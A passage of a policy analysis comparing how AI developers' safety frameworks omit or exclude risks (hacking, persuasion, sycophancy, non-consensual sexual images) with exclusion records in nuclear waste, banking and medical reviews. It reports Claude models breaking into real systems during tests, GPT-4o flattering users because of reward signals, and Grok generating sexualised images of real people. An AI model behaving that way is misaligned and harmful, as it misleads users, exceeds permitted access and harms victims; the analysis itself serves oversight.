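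OpenAI wrote the new framework to meet legal obligations, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires them to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI cites no incident as a reason for the change, and there is no good public evidence that a model's persuasiveness has swung an election or caused harm on the scale the *Preparedness Framework* requires. The return of manipulation to the framework therefore does not show that harm has proved the critics right.

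The lack of evidence doesn't show that OpenAI was right either. People rarely know what changed their minds, so harm from persuasion is difficult to trace. When OpenAI stopped assessing its models for persuasion before release, the public lost a series of measurements that could have shown whether the risk was growing. Bogen's worry about the timing was reasonable, whether or not any harm has followed.

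### Hacking ability

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI explained its "low" level for hacking with the sentence "We exclude vulnerability discovery", meaning the discovery of software flaws that an attacker could use. It reasoned that the harm comes mainly from building an exploit (a working method of using such a flaw) and deploying it against a target.

That sentence, which makes OpenAI look careless when quoted alone, applied to the lowest level of its scale. The "high" level covered models that could find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and develop exploits for them without human help. OpenAI left out weaker discovery because such flaws were already cheap to buy. But the scale didn't account for a model that was excellent at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them, even though a skilled criminal could have exploited the flaws it found. In 2025, OpenAI named automated "discovery and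 exploitation" together in its High threshold.

Anthropic's policy was less consistent about cyberattacks. The first version, in September 2023, gave them as an example of an area where future models might become the main source of national security risk. By May 2025, the policy had thresholds for two subjects, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. "Cyber Operations" was the only entry on a second list, for capabilities that needed serious investigation but had no clear threshold. Its description included finding new chains of zero-day exploits and carrying out large, hard-to-detect intrusions.

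Anthropic said it had not set a threshold because, by the time models had these abilities, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary. For example, defenders might be able to use the same abilities. In the meantime, it would consult experts and test its models, and it hoped to publish updates about every six months. It would also consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced hacking skills.

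Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its changelog entry describes that version as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a separate explanation. Version 3.1, from 2 April, has four rows of thresholds, none of them for hacking, and no longer includes the second list. Anthropic generally defends its short list by saying that other teams deal with risks such as cyberattacks, and that defence presumably applies here too.

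The rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. On the same day, Anthropic's staff got access to an early version of the model Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The entry on hacking therefore disappeared just as it was about to become relevant, though the shared date doesn't show that one event influenced the other.

Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. It solved all 35 hacking puzzles that Anthropic used from a public benchmark, in all ten attempts. In an outside test, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. But it failed a simulation involving industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox (a sealed-off test environment).

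On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the general public, largely because of these skills. Instead it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic had gone through the policy's threat models and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Someone who read only that part of the assessment would not have guessed that the company was about to withhold the model.

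### A failed list or good judgement?

One reading of this history is that Anthropic's list left out the risk that mattered most, hacking. The company had named it in its previous policy, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds for it. The rewrite removed hacking when there was more reason to include it than before, because the danger was becoming easier to see. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that models already had sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025, and that Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 was a marked advance in February 2026.

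The other reading is that Anthropic's judgement worked for a risk that was not on the list. Anthropic tested for hacking although no threshold required it to, and it limited access to the model before the public could use it. Five days before the announcement, it had also added to its policy that it would strongly consider pausing "even in cases not covered". Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it made this change because readers had found the wording unclear, and that it had always been free to pause.

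A threshold might even have done worse. If Anthropic had tied one to the puzzle benchmark, a perfect score would have shown only that the puzzles had become too easy. The company learned much more by trying the model on real software. A simple rule against release could also have kept the model from the people who needed it to fix their systems.

Both readings fit what happened, and they differ mainly in what they imply about the next case. One good decision is weak evidence that a company's judgement is reliable, because companies announce the models they withhold but may never learn about, or publicise, the ones they should have withheld. The decision about Mythos Preview was also easier than one about a slower or less visible danger would be, because a model that breaks into web browsers is hard to overlook.

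Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra over possible critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI had a published threshold for hacking and Anthropic did not, yet both held back a model. A threshold may therefore matter little to the first decision when the danger is obvious and the company takes it seriously, but it matters more to outsiders. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any rule about hacking in its policy, whereas OpenAI would have had to explain how a release fitted its published standard.

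The 2025 policy may also have helped by suggesting a response. Limiting access to selected partners is very close to the "tiered access controls" in Anthropic's old entry on hacking. Nobody outside the company knows whether its staff had that entry in mind. Still, writing down a possible response to a risk takes little effort, and a company can do it before it knows where to set a threshold.

Hacking has continued to affect Anthropic's decisions even though it is not on the policy's list. None of the five changes in the July 2026 version adds a row for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, reported in July, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The company had turned off the models' hacking safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment gave the models internet access.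 The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a fourth incident in August.

These incidents influenced the company's next risk report, which still had no chapter on hacking. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls hacking "the single heaviest driver of change in the whole document". Hacking appears, for example, in the rating for misaligned AI and in the appendix on protecting models from theft. The policy covers a model that hacks somebody against its developer's wishes, since that is misalignment, but it has no equivalent category for criminals who get a model to hack somebody for them. Yet Anthropic reported in September that it had disrupted a series of such operations over six months, some by suspected state-sponsored groups.

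thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that hacking is still not among the core threats. He understands the argument that it is not catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks that in practice the company has to deal with it. That seems right, since it already does. In October, when Anthropic (2026) launched a programme to help protect infrastructure and free software, it admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", even though its partners had found many vulnerabilities. In November it postponed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

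A row for hacking would have required Anthropic to publish a rating of the risk every few months, as it does for its four listed threats. Readers could then have seen whether the danger was rising before the company had to delay a release. The row might not have changed any of the decisions described above.

### Sycophancy

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, nine days after revising its framework. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

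OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by having a model write answers, scoring the answers with several "reward signals", and adjusting the model to score higher. One signal might reward correct answers and another safe ones. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company thinks that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

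OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. But none of the tests the company ran before a release measured it. The safety tests that could stop a launch were mostly about malicious users, and in this case the users had done nothing wrong. The *Preparedness Framework* covers small updates only if a model's capabilities increase unexpectedly, whereas this update changed GPT-4o's personality.

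When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, it said it would keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being. In its account of the April update, it admitted that its research on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users had not yet become part of the release process. The old persuasion category probably wouldn't have caught the problem, because it measured how well a model changes people's minds, and this model was telling people they were right. But the case shows that studying a risk does little to protect users if the findings can't delay a release.

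Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their main concerns were its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model and later called the decision "the wrong call".

Knowing the outcome makes the testers' comments look more decisive than they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is

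0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14%.

The testers' unease nearly triples the estimated probability of a fault, but about six out of seven such updates would still be fine. A company that cancelled every such launch would mostly cancel good ones. Delaying a few days to find out what was bothering the testers would be easier to justify. Even that might have failed in April, because the testers' comments pointed to style, and someone could have spent those days checking the wrong thing.

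OpenAI's trial with users before launch could not reliably show whether the model was too flattering, because those users had the same bias as the new reward signal. If people like being flattered, they will rate a flattering model highly both in training and in the trial.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the effect. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions.

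The company followed up on at least part of this. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results from a sycophancy test in which lower scores are better. The main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for a recent GPT-4o. In October, the company announced that it would add emotional reliance and some mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models.

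No one knows how much harm the April update did in its few days of use. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven California lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, and blamed the model for suicides and delusions. Those allegations concern GPT-4o more generally, so even if the courts accepted them, they would not show how much harm this one update did.

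Sycophancy doesn't fit neatly into either of the usual classes, omissions and deliberate exclusions. OpenAI had written rules against it, so it was not an omission, but nobody had added it to the release tests that could stop a launch. OpenAI has not described any decision to exclude it from those tests. A company can look for this kind of gap with little effort by asking, for each of its published rules, which test a model would fail if it broke that rule.

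### Sexual images without consent

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the pictures were of children. Grok posted the results publicly, often as a reply to the woman's own photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group could not tell how many of the adults were real people who had not consented.

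xAI had a safety framework, which it had last updated in August 2025. It dealt with malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, it concentrated on events that could kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion of damage, such as attacks with biological weapons or on critical infrastructure. None of the threshold lists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had an entry for intimate images either.

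A threshold on dangerous capabilities would have been poorly suited to fake nude pictures. Software for making them had existed for years, so the danger didn't begin with a new capability. Grok made access easier by letting people create the pictures quickly and for free, on a network where they could immediately reach the victim and people she knew.

Leaving the risk outside the scope of these frameworks was therefore defensible, provided that another process dealt with it. At xAI, that process was the acceptable use policy, which banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The policy applied to users, but xAI's own product carried out many of the requests it prohibited, so the policy was a weak substitute for a safeguard.

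The company also had a clear warning. In August 2025, Grok's new video tool, which had a "spicy" setting, produced a topless video of Taylor Swift for a reporter at The Verge who had not asked for nudity. Consumer groups then asked American regulators to investigate. Researchers had also listed the risk, though not always prominently. The MIT AI Risk Repository includes "humiliating or sexual imagery" in its subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, where someone reading only the labels would probably not expect it.

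Lawmakers had acted too, but some of their measures had not yet taken effect. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such images, including those made with AI, but gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them. The UK had passed a law in 2025 against creating such images but had not yet brought it into force.

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tool on its platform to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for abuse instead of preventing it. Days later, X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. In later tests, Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok, sometimes after telling it that the person had not consented.

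Governments responded within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. The UK brought its new offence into force in February. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. But it found it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act did not cover every kind of chatbot. The government then promised to change the law.

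The European Commission's investigation, opened on 26 January, is the most relevant to risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of a new feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission is examining whether X did so for Grok and whether it limited the resulting harm. A company in X's position can't justify skipping this assessment by showing that its catastrophic-risk framework covered other risks.

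## Records of excluded items in nuclear waste, banking and evidence reviews

A regulator that suspects a company of skipping a risk assessment, as the European Commission does with X, can ask for the company's documents. It will learn much more from them if the company also kept a dated exclusion record that gives the reason for each exclusion and the conditions for reconsidering it. Nuclear waste agencies, banks and medical researchers have kept similar records for years, usually because a regulator or a journal expected it.

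### Screening a nuclear waste repository

The US Department of Energy runs the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), where it buries waste from nuclear weapons work in a salt bed deep under New Mexico. The waste is contaminated with plutonium and similar elements, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires the department to show that releases will stay below its limits for 10,000 years after the site closes. Nobody can test such a forecast, so it depends on a computer model and on whether the department thought of everything the model should include.

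The EPA's rules therefore require the department to identify every process or event that might affect the site, say which ones the model includes, and document its reasons for leaving out the rest. Engineers call these items features, events and processes, or FEPs. A pocket of brine under the site is a feature, an earthquake is an event, and the rusting of steel drums is a process.

The US Department of Energy's *Appendix SCR-2019 Feature, Event, and Process Screening for PA* (2019) explains how the department built the list. It started from a 1993 Swedish compilation that drew on nine earlier studies. The Swedish compilers had struck out items irrelevant to their own design, and the department put these back, since an item that doesn't matter in one repository may matter in another. It added items specific to the site and asked project staff and stakeholders to look for gaps. Then it merged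 duplicates and overlapping details. For example, "Smoking", "Household Dust and Fumes" and "Showers and Humidifiers" all became part of "Inhalation". The 1996 application had 237 items and included the unedited list in an attachment.

The department can drop an item from the model on any of three grounds:

- **Regulation:** the EPA has already ruled that the model need not cover it. For instance, the model can ignore what future drillers do with a borehole after they have drilled it.
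- **Probability:** it has less than one chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years.
- **Consequence:** leaving it out would not significantly change the predicted releases, or the item would help contain the waste, so that ignoring it is cautious.

The probability limit averages one in 100 million per year, but the screening is not that precise. The department admits that it could not estimate a meaningful probability for most of the items it dropped as too unlikely, and gave qualitative arguments instead. If a natural event has left no trace in the surrounding region, the department assumes that its probability is zero. TEPCO's engineers used similar reasoning when they left out an earthquake off Fukushima because they had no record of one. The argument is stronger at WIPP because rocks preserve evidence for millions of years, while historical records of tsunamis cover a few centuries.

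Because the limit applies to each item separately, 100 dropped events could together have a probability of nearly 1%.

Some items could be excluded on more than one ground, but the department classifies each under the most practical one and prefers regulation where it applies. This saves work. However, if the EPA changed a rule, the department might have no written argument about the probability or consequences of the items that the rule had excluded.

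The department also removed items about errors in building and running the site, because it has quality controls to prevent them. In February 2014 a truck caught fire underground, and nine days later a waste drum burst. Workers at another site had packed the drum with an absorbent that reacted with its contents. The department stopped burying waste for nearly three years, according to the EPA. The 10,000-year model was never meant to cover accidents before closure, which other safety rules address, so leaving them out was mostly a matter of scope. But having procedures to prevent errors is a weaker reason to exclude them than having another assessment that covers them, and a reviewer could have asked the department for the stronger reason.

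### An entry that came back

WIPP's approval lasts only if the EPA renews it every five years. The agency first certified the site in 1998 and had recertified it four times by October 2024, according to the EPA (2024). The department re-examines its list before each application. For the first renewal, EPA's *Compliance Recertification Application Review* (2006) confirmed that 106 of the 237 items had not changed since the original application. The list grew to 245 items in 2009 and has stayed at that number. The 2019 review had these results:

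| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| No change | 161 |
| New information, same decision | 80 |
| New decision | 4 |

Two of the four new decisions only changed the reason for leaving an item out. In a third, the department dropped an item about the mechanical breakdown of the barriers that close off filled areas, because it now builds these barriers from salt. The fourth brought an excluded item back into the model.

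That item is W52, "Radiolysis of Brine". Radiation from the waste splits the water in brine, which releases hydrogen. The gas raises the pressure in the sealed rooms and affects how much brine they hold. The department had left the item out on grounds of consequence, citing a 1979 report, because it thought rusting iron and microbes would produce far more gas than radiolysis would.

Like the other entries, W52 has a number, a decision, a summary of new information and a longer argument. The summary lists two reasons for the reversal. The waste now contained more material that emits alpha particles, the type of radiation that matters most here, and a new comparison showed that radiolysis would produce gas on the same order of magnitude as microbes would. The longer argument includes experiments from 1993, in which researchers added plutonium to brines for about six months and measured the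 hydrogen, and an explanation of how the model uses the results.

An outsider can check this reasoning, and the first reason is incomplete. In another entry, the department gives the total activity of its long-lived alpha-emitting waste in each application. It was 3.44 million curies in 1996, fell to 2.06 million in 2014 and rose to 3.30 million in 2019. That was a 60% increase in five years, but the total was still slightly below the 1996 figure. If the gas was negligible with the 1996 inventory, more waste can't by itself explain why it stopped being negligible. The new comparison probably mattered more, which suggests the department could have brought the item back earlier if it had done the calculation earlier.

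The EPA also influences what the record contains. After the 2014 application, the agency questioned some of the department's assumptions about brine, and the department rewrote the related arguments. The agency also recommended doubling the assumed corrosion rate of submerged steel, and the department agreed.

The Yucca Mountain project, a proposed repository in Nevada, used similar methods. *Yucca Mountain Feature, Event, and Process (FEP) Analysis* describes five steps, which start with a broad list of items and end with scenarios built from the items that passed screening. The project's *Features, Events, and Processes for the Total System Performance Assessment* documents the decision on each item and its technical basis. A formal change notice records even a small correction, changing a single decision to "Excluded – low consequence" and giving the page.

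### A master list for many countries

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, maintains a database that lets countries compare their lists. The database contains a master list of items relevant to any deep repository and lists from individual projects. The NEA can map every item on a project's list to one or more items on the master list. A national agency can then look for master items that have no counterpart on its own list, and check whether it rejected them or never thought of them.

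The first version came out in 2000 with eight project lists, and three more lists followed in 2006. The NEA published a master list with a new grouping in 2019 and made a minor update in 2024 after reviewing recent safety cases. Anyone can browse the lists, and users with accounts can send corrections.

The database is useful to regulators too. The Environment Agency's *The NEA International FEP Database* describes work in England and Wales on procedures for using it to review an applicant's safety case. A regulator with an independent list doesn't have to rely on the applicant's idea of what is relevant. The regulator's list is only partly independent, though, because it may draw on the same earlier studies as the applicant's.

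### Risks missing from a bank's model

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies can use their own models to work out how much capital (money from shareholders) to hold to absorb losses. For many years the main measure has been value-at-risk, or VaR, the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in 100. Banks also calculate a stressed VaR using data from a crisis.

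VaR can miss a risk that hasn't shown up in the data. If a central bank holds its currency at a fixed rate, a year of prices will show almost no movement, so a model based on them will estimate little risk. In January 2015 the Swiss National Bank stopped capping the value of the franc, which rose by about a fifth against the euro in a day.

British regulators deal with such gaps through a framework called "risks not in VaR", or RNIV. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, first published its policy statement on market risk in 2013, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS13/13* (2013). The version for 2027, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Market risk* (2026), tells a bank to take these steps:

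1. At least every quarter, identify the risks that its models miss or capture poorly. The PRA reviews the results and can require additions.
2. Calculate VaR and stressed VaR for each missing risk, if it has enough data and the method suits the risk.
3. For any other missing risk, use a stress test, which estimates the loss from a severe but specified event. The test must be at least as cautious as the bank's treatment of comparable risks.
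4. Add up the results without assuming that a gain on one missing risk would offset a loss on another.
5. Hold capital against the total, generally using a three-month average of estimates made at least monthly.

The fourth step can make a large difference. If three missing risks have VaRs of £4 million, £3 million and £2 million, the bank has to count £9 million before it applies the regulator's multipliers. If the risks were independent and their losses were roughly normally distributed, their combined VaR would be about £5.4 million (√(4² + 3² + 2²)). The extra £3.6 million is a reasonable allowance for not knowing how the risks are related, and it gives the bank a reason to improve its model.

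The third step is just as important for a risk without data. OpenAI's criteria keep a risk off its tracked list if tests can't measure it. A bank that can't calculate the value at risk (VaR) for a risk must instead estimate it cautiously by other means. The estimate may be poor, but the risk still affects how much capital the bank holds.

A bank must also tell the PRA about changes to the framework, which makes it harder to shorten its list of missing risks without the PRA noticing. The bank must give notice in advance if a change would affect its total capital requirement for market risk by 5%, or the part for missing risks by 10%. If a bank holds £500 million against market risk, including £60 million for missing risks, a £6 million change to the latter requires advance notice.

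Because each listed item has a cost, a bank may also have a reason to leave items off the list or choose a mild stress test. It might also define its risks broadly, because it can offset within a risk but not between risks. The PRA's power to add items limits this, but only if its staff know enough about the bank's trades to notice what is missing.

From 2028 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) plans to replace the framework with "risks not in models", which covers the newer measures that will succeed VaR. Under the 2028 version of the PRA's *Market risk* (2026), a bank will need a single inventory of every limitation and assumption that might affect its results, such as numbers that experts chose by judgement and data borrowed from similar products. The bank will hold extra capital only against the risks it considers material. Grant Thornton's *FRTB regulation* describes the PRA's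 ongoing revisions to other parts of the rules for internal models, so the details could still change.

Separating the listing of weaknesses from charging for them should make banks more willing to list minor ones. It also shifts the dispute to which weaknesses count as material, and the bank makes the first decision on that.

### How well banks follow the method

There seem to be no published figures on how well UK banks do this, but the European Central Bank examined a similar practice at all 31 large euro-area banks under its supervision that had approved market risk models. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* found that 21 of them had a process for identifying risks outside the model, and that the process led to an add-on to VaR or capital at only ten of those 21.

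A bank without an add-on did not necessarily do a bad job, since its missing risks may have been small. But the inspectors recorded 73 shortcomings in this area. Most were missing or inadequate estimates of how large the risks were. Some banks had not estimated every risk they had identified, and some had not considered the risks' combined size. Less often, a bank had no framework, or its framework did not cover every kind of missing risk.

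The inspectors also found that some banks had left trading positions out of their models without giving good reasons, although the models should generally have covered them.

Banks had some excuse, because the ECB clarified its expectations during the review. The results still show that a bank can list a missing risk without doing anything about it. British banks might do better because the PRA's instructions are more explicit, but there is also pressure to keep the work manageable. In 2020 the PRA proposed weekly estimates and settled for monthly ones after consultation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Market risk calculation of risks not in value at risk*.

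### Studies left out of a review

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study relevant to a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and to combine the results. They can change the answer by leaving out inconvenient studies, so readers need to know which studies they excluded and why.

PRISMA 2020, a checklist by Page and colleagues (2021), is the best-known standard for reporting such reviews. Authors who follow it should show how many records they found and how many remained after each stage, ideally in a flow diagram. For example, they might find 3,000 records, read 150 reports in full and include 20 of them. Under a separate item, they should also cite any excluded study that might appear to qualify and explain why they excluded it. In this example, readers could see from the diagram that 130 reports were excluded after being read in full, but they would need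 the citations to check whether an exclusion was fair.

AMSTAR 2 (Shea et al., 2017) is a tool for judging the quality of a finished review. One of its 16 items is whether the review lists the excluded studies and justifies each exclusion. This item is critical by default, so a review that fails it can't be rated above "low" confidence, however good the rest is. Excluding a study has very little effect on the rating if the review lists it with a reason.

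A dispute over the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer, shows how outsiders can use such information. In 2018 Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson accused a review by Cochrane, a network that produces medical reviews, of missing nearly half of the eligible trials. Cochrane's editors investigated and replied that the review had missed a small number of trials, and that these made little or no difference to its main results. The review had published its criteria and its lists of studies, so both sides could argue about particular trials, but they still did not agree.

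The MIT AI Risk Repository similarly keeps a public spreadsheet of every document about AI risk that its team accepts or rejects. Anyone can suggest a document, and at least one reviewer checks it against the team's criteria. An outsider could ask, for example, why the team accepted an article in December 2024 that was solely about harm to animals, when its rules exclude documents about a single category of risk. The team might answer that those harms belong in several categories.

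This record lists documents, so readers can't use it to look up an individual risk that the team set aside. For example, the team might reject a paper about structural engineers losing the ability to check calculations because it covers a single industry. The spreadsheet would list the paper as rejected, but a reader looking for the risk would have to know that the paper existed. The spreadsheet also can't include reasons for leaving out articles that the team found but never read.

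### Hazard logs

A hazard log is a list of the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers keep one throughout the life of an aircraft, a railway or a piece of medical software, and the English NHS requires one for health software. Each entry usually lists the hazard, its causes, the measures against it, an owner, a status and the evidence for that status. When engineers have controlled a hazard, they mark it as closed and leave it in the log. If they decide a hazard is not credible, good practice is to mark it as cancelled, with the reason, instead of deleting it.

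Suppose a hospital buys drug pumps with a quiet alarm. Its safety team closes the hazard because a nurse is always within earshot on an open ward. Three years later the hospital moves patients to single rooms. If the log still has the entry and the reason for closing it, someone planning the move can search for "earshot" and reopen it. If the team had deleted the entry, the planner would have to identify the hazard again without the people who first noticed it.

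A closed hazard differs from an excluded one because the team believes the controls on it work and has to maintain them. The log also helps only if somebody reads it, as the unfinished hazards in the Nimrod's safety case showed. It is most useful if each entry states the assumption whose failure would reopen it, since readers can't tell from a label such as "closed" when to look again.

### Comparing the records

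The methods share a basic form, but they ask for different things and put pressure on their authors in different ways.

| Method | What authors record | Who reviews it | What reopens an item | What an exclusion costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository screening | Every item, kept or dropped, with an argument | The EPA, at WIPP | Five-yearly renewal, or a change to the site or design | Writing an argument that satisfies the regulator |
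| Risks not in VaR | Each risk the model misses, with its estimated size | The bank, then the PRA | Quarterly review | Capital |
| Excluded-study list | Studies that seem to qualify, with reasons | Journal reviewers and readers | An update or a challenge | Little, if the authors give a reason |
| MIT repository's spreadsheet | Accepted and rejected documents | The team and the public | No stated trigger | Little |
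| Hazard log | All hazards, including closed ones, with evidence | The project's safety staff, sometimes an independent adviser | A design change, an accident or new evidence | Finding evidence for closure |

The work of excluding an item, and the gain from staying silent about it, affect what people are tempted to do. At WIPP, the department has to work on an item whether it keeps or drops it, so being honest about the list adds fairly little work. A bank has more to gain from silence, so it needs a supervisor who can add items. A medical reviewer can drop a study with a few words, so catching a bad exclusion depends largely on whether a reader knows the study well enough to object.

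Scheduled reviews and specific triggers catch different problems. WIPP's five-yearly review makes someone look at items that nobody is worried about, but a problem that appears in the first year could go unexamined for four more. The department therefore also has a procedure for checking the list when plans change. A trigger such as "reopen if nurses move out of earshot" prompts a review sooner, but only for changes that somebody foresaw. Organisations should use both methods if they have the resources.

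### Whether the records improve decisions

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether organisations that record excluded items make better decisions than those that don't. A simple comparison would be hard to interpret, because organisations with careful records also tend to have more money, stricter regulators and better-trained staff.

The brine entry is the best evidence from WIPP because a scheduled review led the department to correct its model, and outsiders can see why. But the EPA recertified the site in 2022 on the basis of that application, so the correction did not change the final decision. The department might also have found the problem without a formal list, since its chemists were already studying gas in the repository.

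In banking, the framework has a measurable effect, because a bank that finds a missing risk may have to hold more capital. The ECB's findings on poor estimates give reason to doubt that the amount is right. In medicine, researchers have mostly studied whether checklists make published reviews more complete. Errors are easier to find in a more complete review, which is a good reason to ask for one, but doctors may still make the same decisions after reading it.

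Researchers could run a small experiment to test whether exclusion records help reviewers find flaws. They could take an old assessment whose flaws they know, give one group of reviewers the assessment alone and another group the assessment with its exclusion record, and count how many flaws each group finds in a day. The group with the record might well find fewer if the record takes most of the day to read.

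### Records that grow too long to read

The 2019 WIPP record has more than 200 pages, and few people will read it from beginning to end. One objection to such records is that experts who write page after page about negligible hazards could be studying serious ones. Length can also hide a weak argument among hundreds of sound ones, and officials can use it as an excuse to sign off a document they haven't read.

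Most readers don't need the whole document, though. The 245 items take up about 180 pages, an average of three quarters of a page each, so someone interested in one item can read its entry in minutes. A summary table of about 15 pages marks which arguments and decisions have changed since the last application. A reader who already knows the 2014 version could read the four new decisions first, then the 80 items with new information.

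Authors can also limit what they explain in full. Cochrane tells its reviewers to list only the excluded studies that a reader might reasonably expect to find, which leaves out thousands of obviously irrelevant search results. Under the PRA's 2028 rules, firms keep the full inventory but do the most demanding work only for material risks. Both approaches depend on judging what is obvious or minor, so keeping the short entries is safer than deleting them.

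If the record is still long, a regulator could check a random sample. Suppose a reviewer closely examines 20 of 200 exclusions. If five have bad reasons, the authors should redo the whole list. If all 20 are sound, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that no more than roughly 14% of the exclusions are unsound. That could still be more than two dozen, so the reviewer should also examine every exclusion that would be catastrophic if wrong. Authors who don't know which entries the reviewer will choose have a reason to write all of them properly.

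## How AI assessments look for unlisted risks and reopen excluded ones

The nearest thing in AI to WIPP's screening rules is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows the code complies with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter is for developers of models that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", mainly those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic expressed support for the code, while Meta refused to sign it, according to Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2025).

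### A fixed list and an open one

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* makes every signatory assess four risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory can't drop any of these. It must also compile a list of its own, in three steps:

1. List risks that the model could create and that might be systemic, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
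2. Analyse the nature of each risk and where it comes from, such as an ability of the model, a tendency in its behaviour or the way people use it.
3. Decide which of the listed risks are systemic. Only these go on to full analysis.

The first step is broad. Companies must draw on examples that include major accidents, environmental harm, concentration of power, "non-human welfare" and intimate images made without consent. They must also consider past incidents, near misses and warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

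Most of the narrowing happens in the third step. The code lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk: it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. Six other features, such as speed and irreversibility, also count but are not essential. A slow harm that society could still repair can therefore qualify, although it would fail OpenAI's fifth criterion. A risk that is hard to measure can qualify too. The four fixed risks need measurable tiers, but a company may use other criteria for a risk on its own list if tiers don't suit that risk.

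The first essential characteristic is the hardest to meet. The code includes intimate images among its examples of risks, but older software could already make them, so a company could list that risk in the first step and drop it in the third.

The engineering firm whose reviewers can no longer check a drawing is harder to decide. The harm would affect society and could spread at scale. It is arguably specific to advanced models, because nobody would have given structural calculations to a weaker one. A company could reply that people also lost skills to calculators and ordinary design software. Both arguments are reasonable, so someone reviewing the assessment would want to know which one the company used.

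### What signatories have to write down

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report must describe how the company identified risks and justify its conclusions about each systemic risk. The European Commission's chapter does not explicitly require the report to include the candidate risks from the first step or the reasons for dropping any of them. WIPP's regulator, by contrast, requires a documented reason for each item left out of the repository model.

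Another provision partly fills this gap. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. Dropping a serious risk is surely a key decision. But a company doesn't have to keep this information in one place, so its reasons may be scattered across emails and minutes until an official asks for them. Officials are also unlikely to ask about a risk if they don't know the company considered it.

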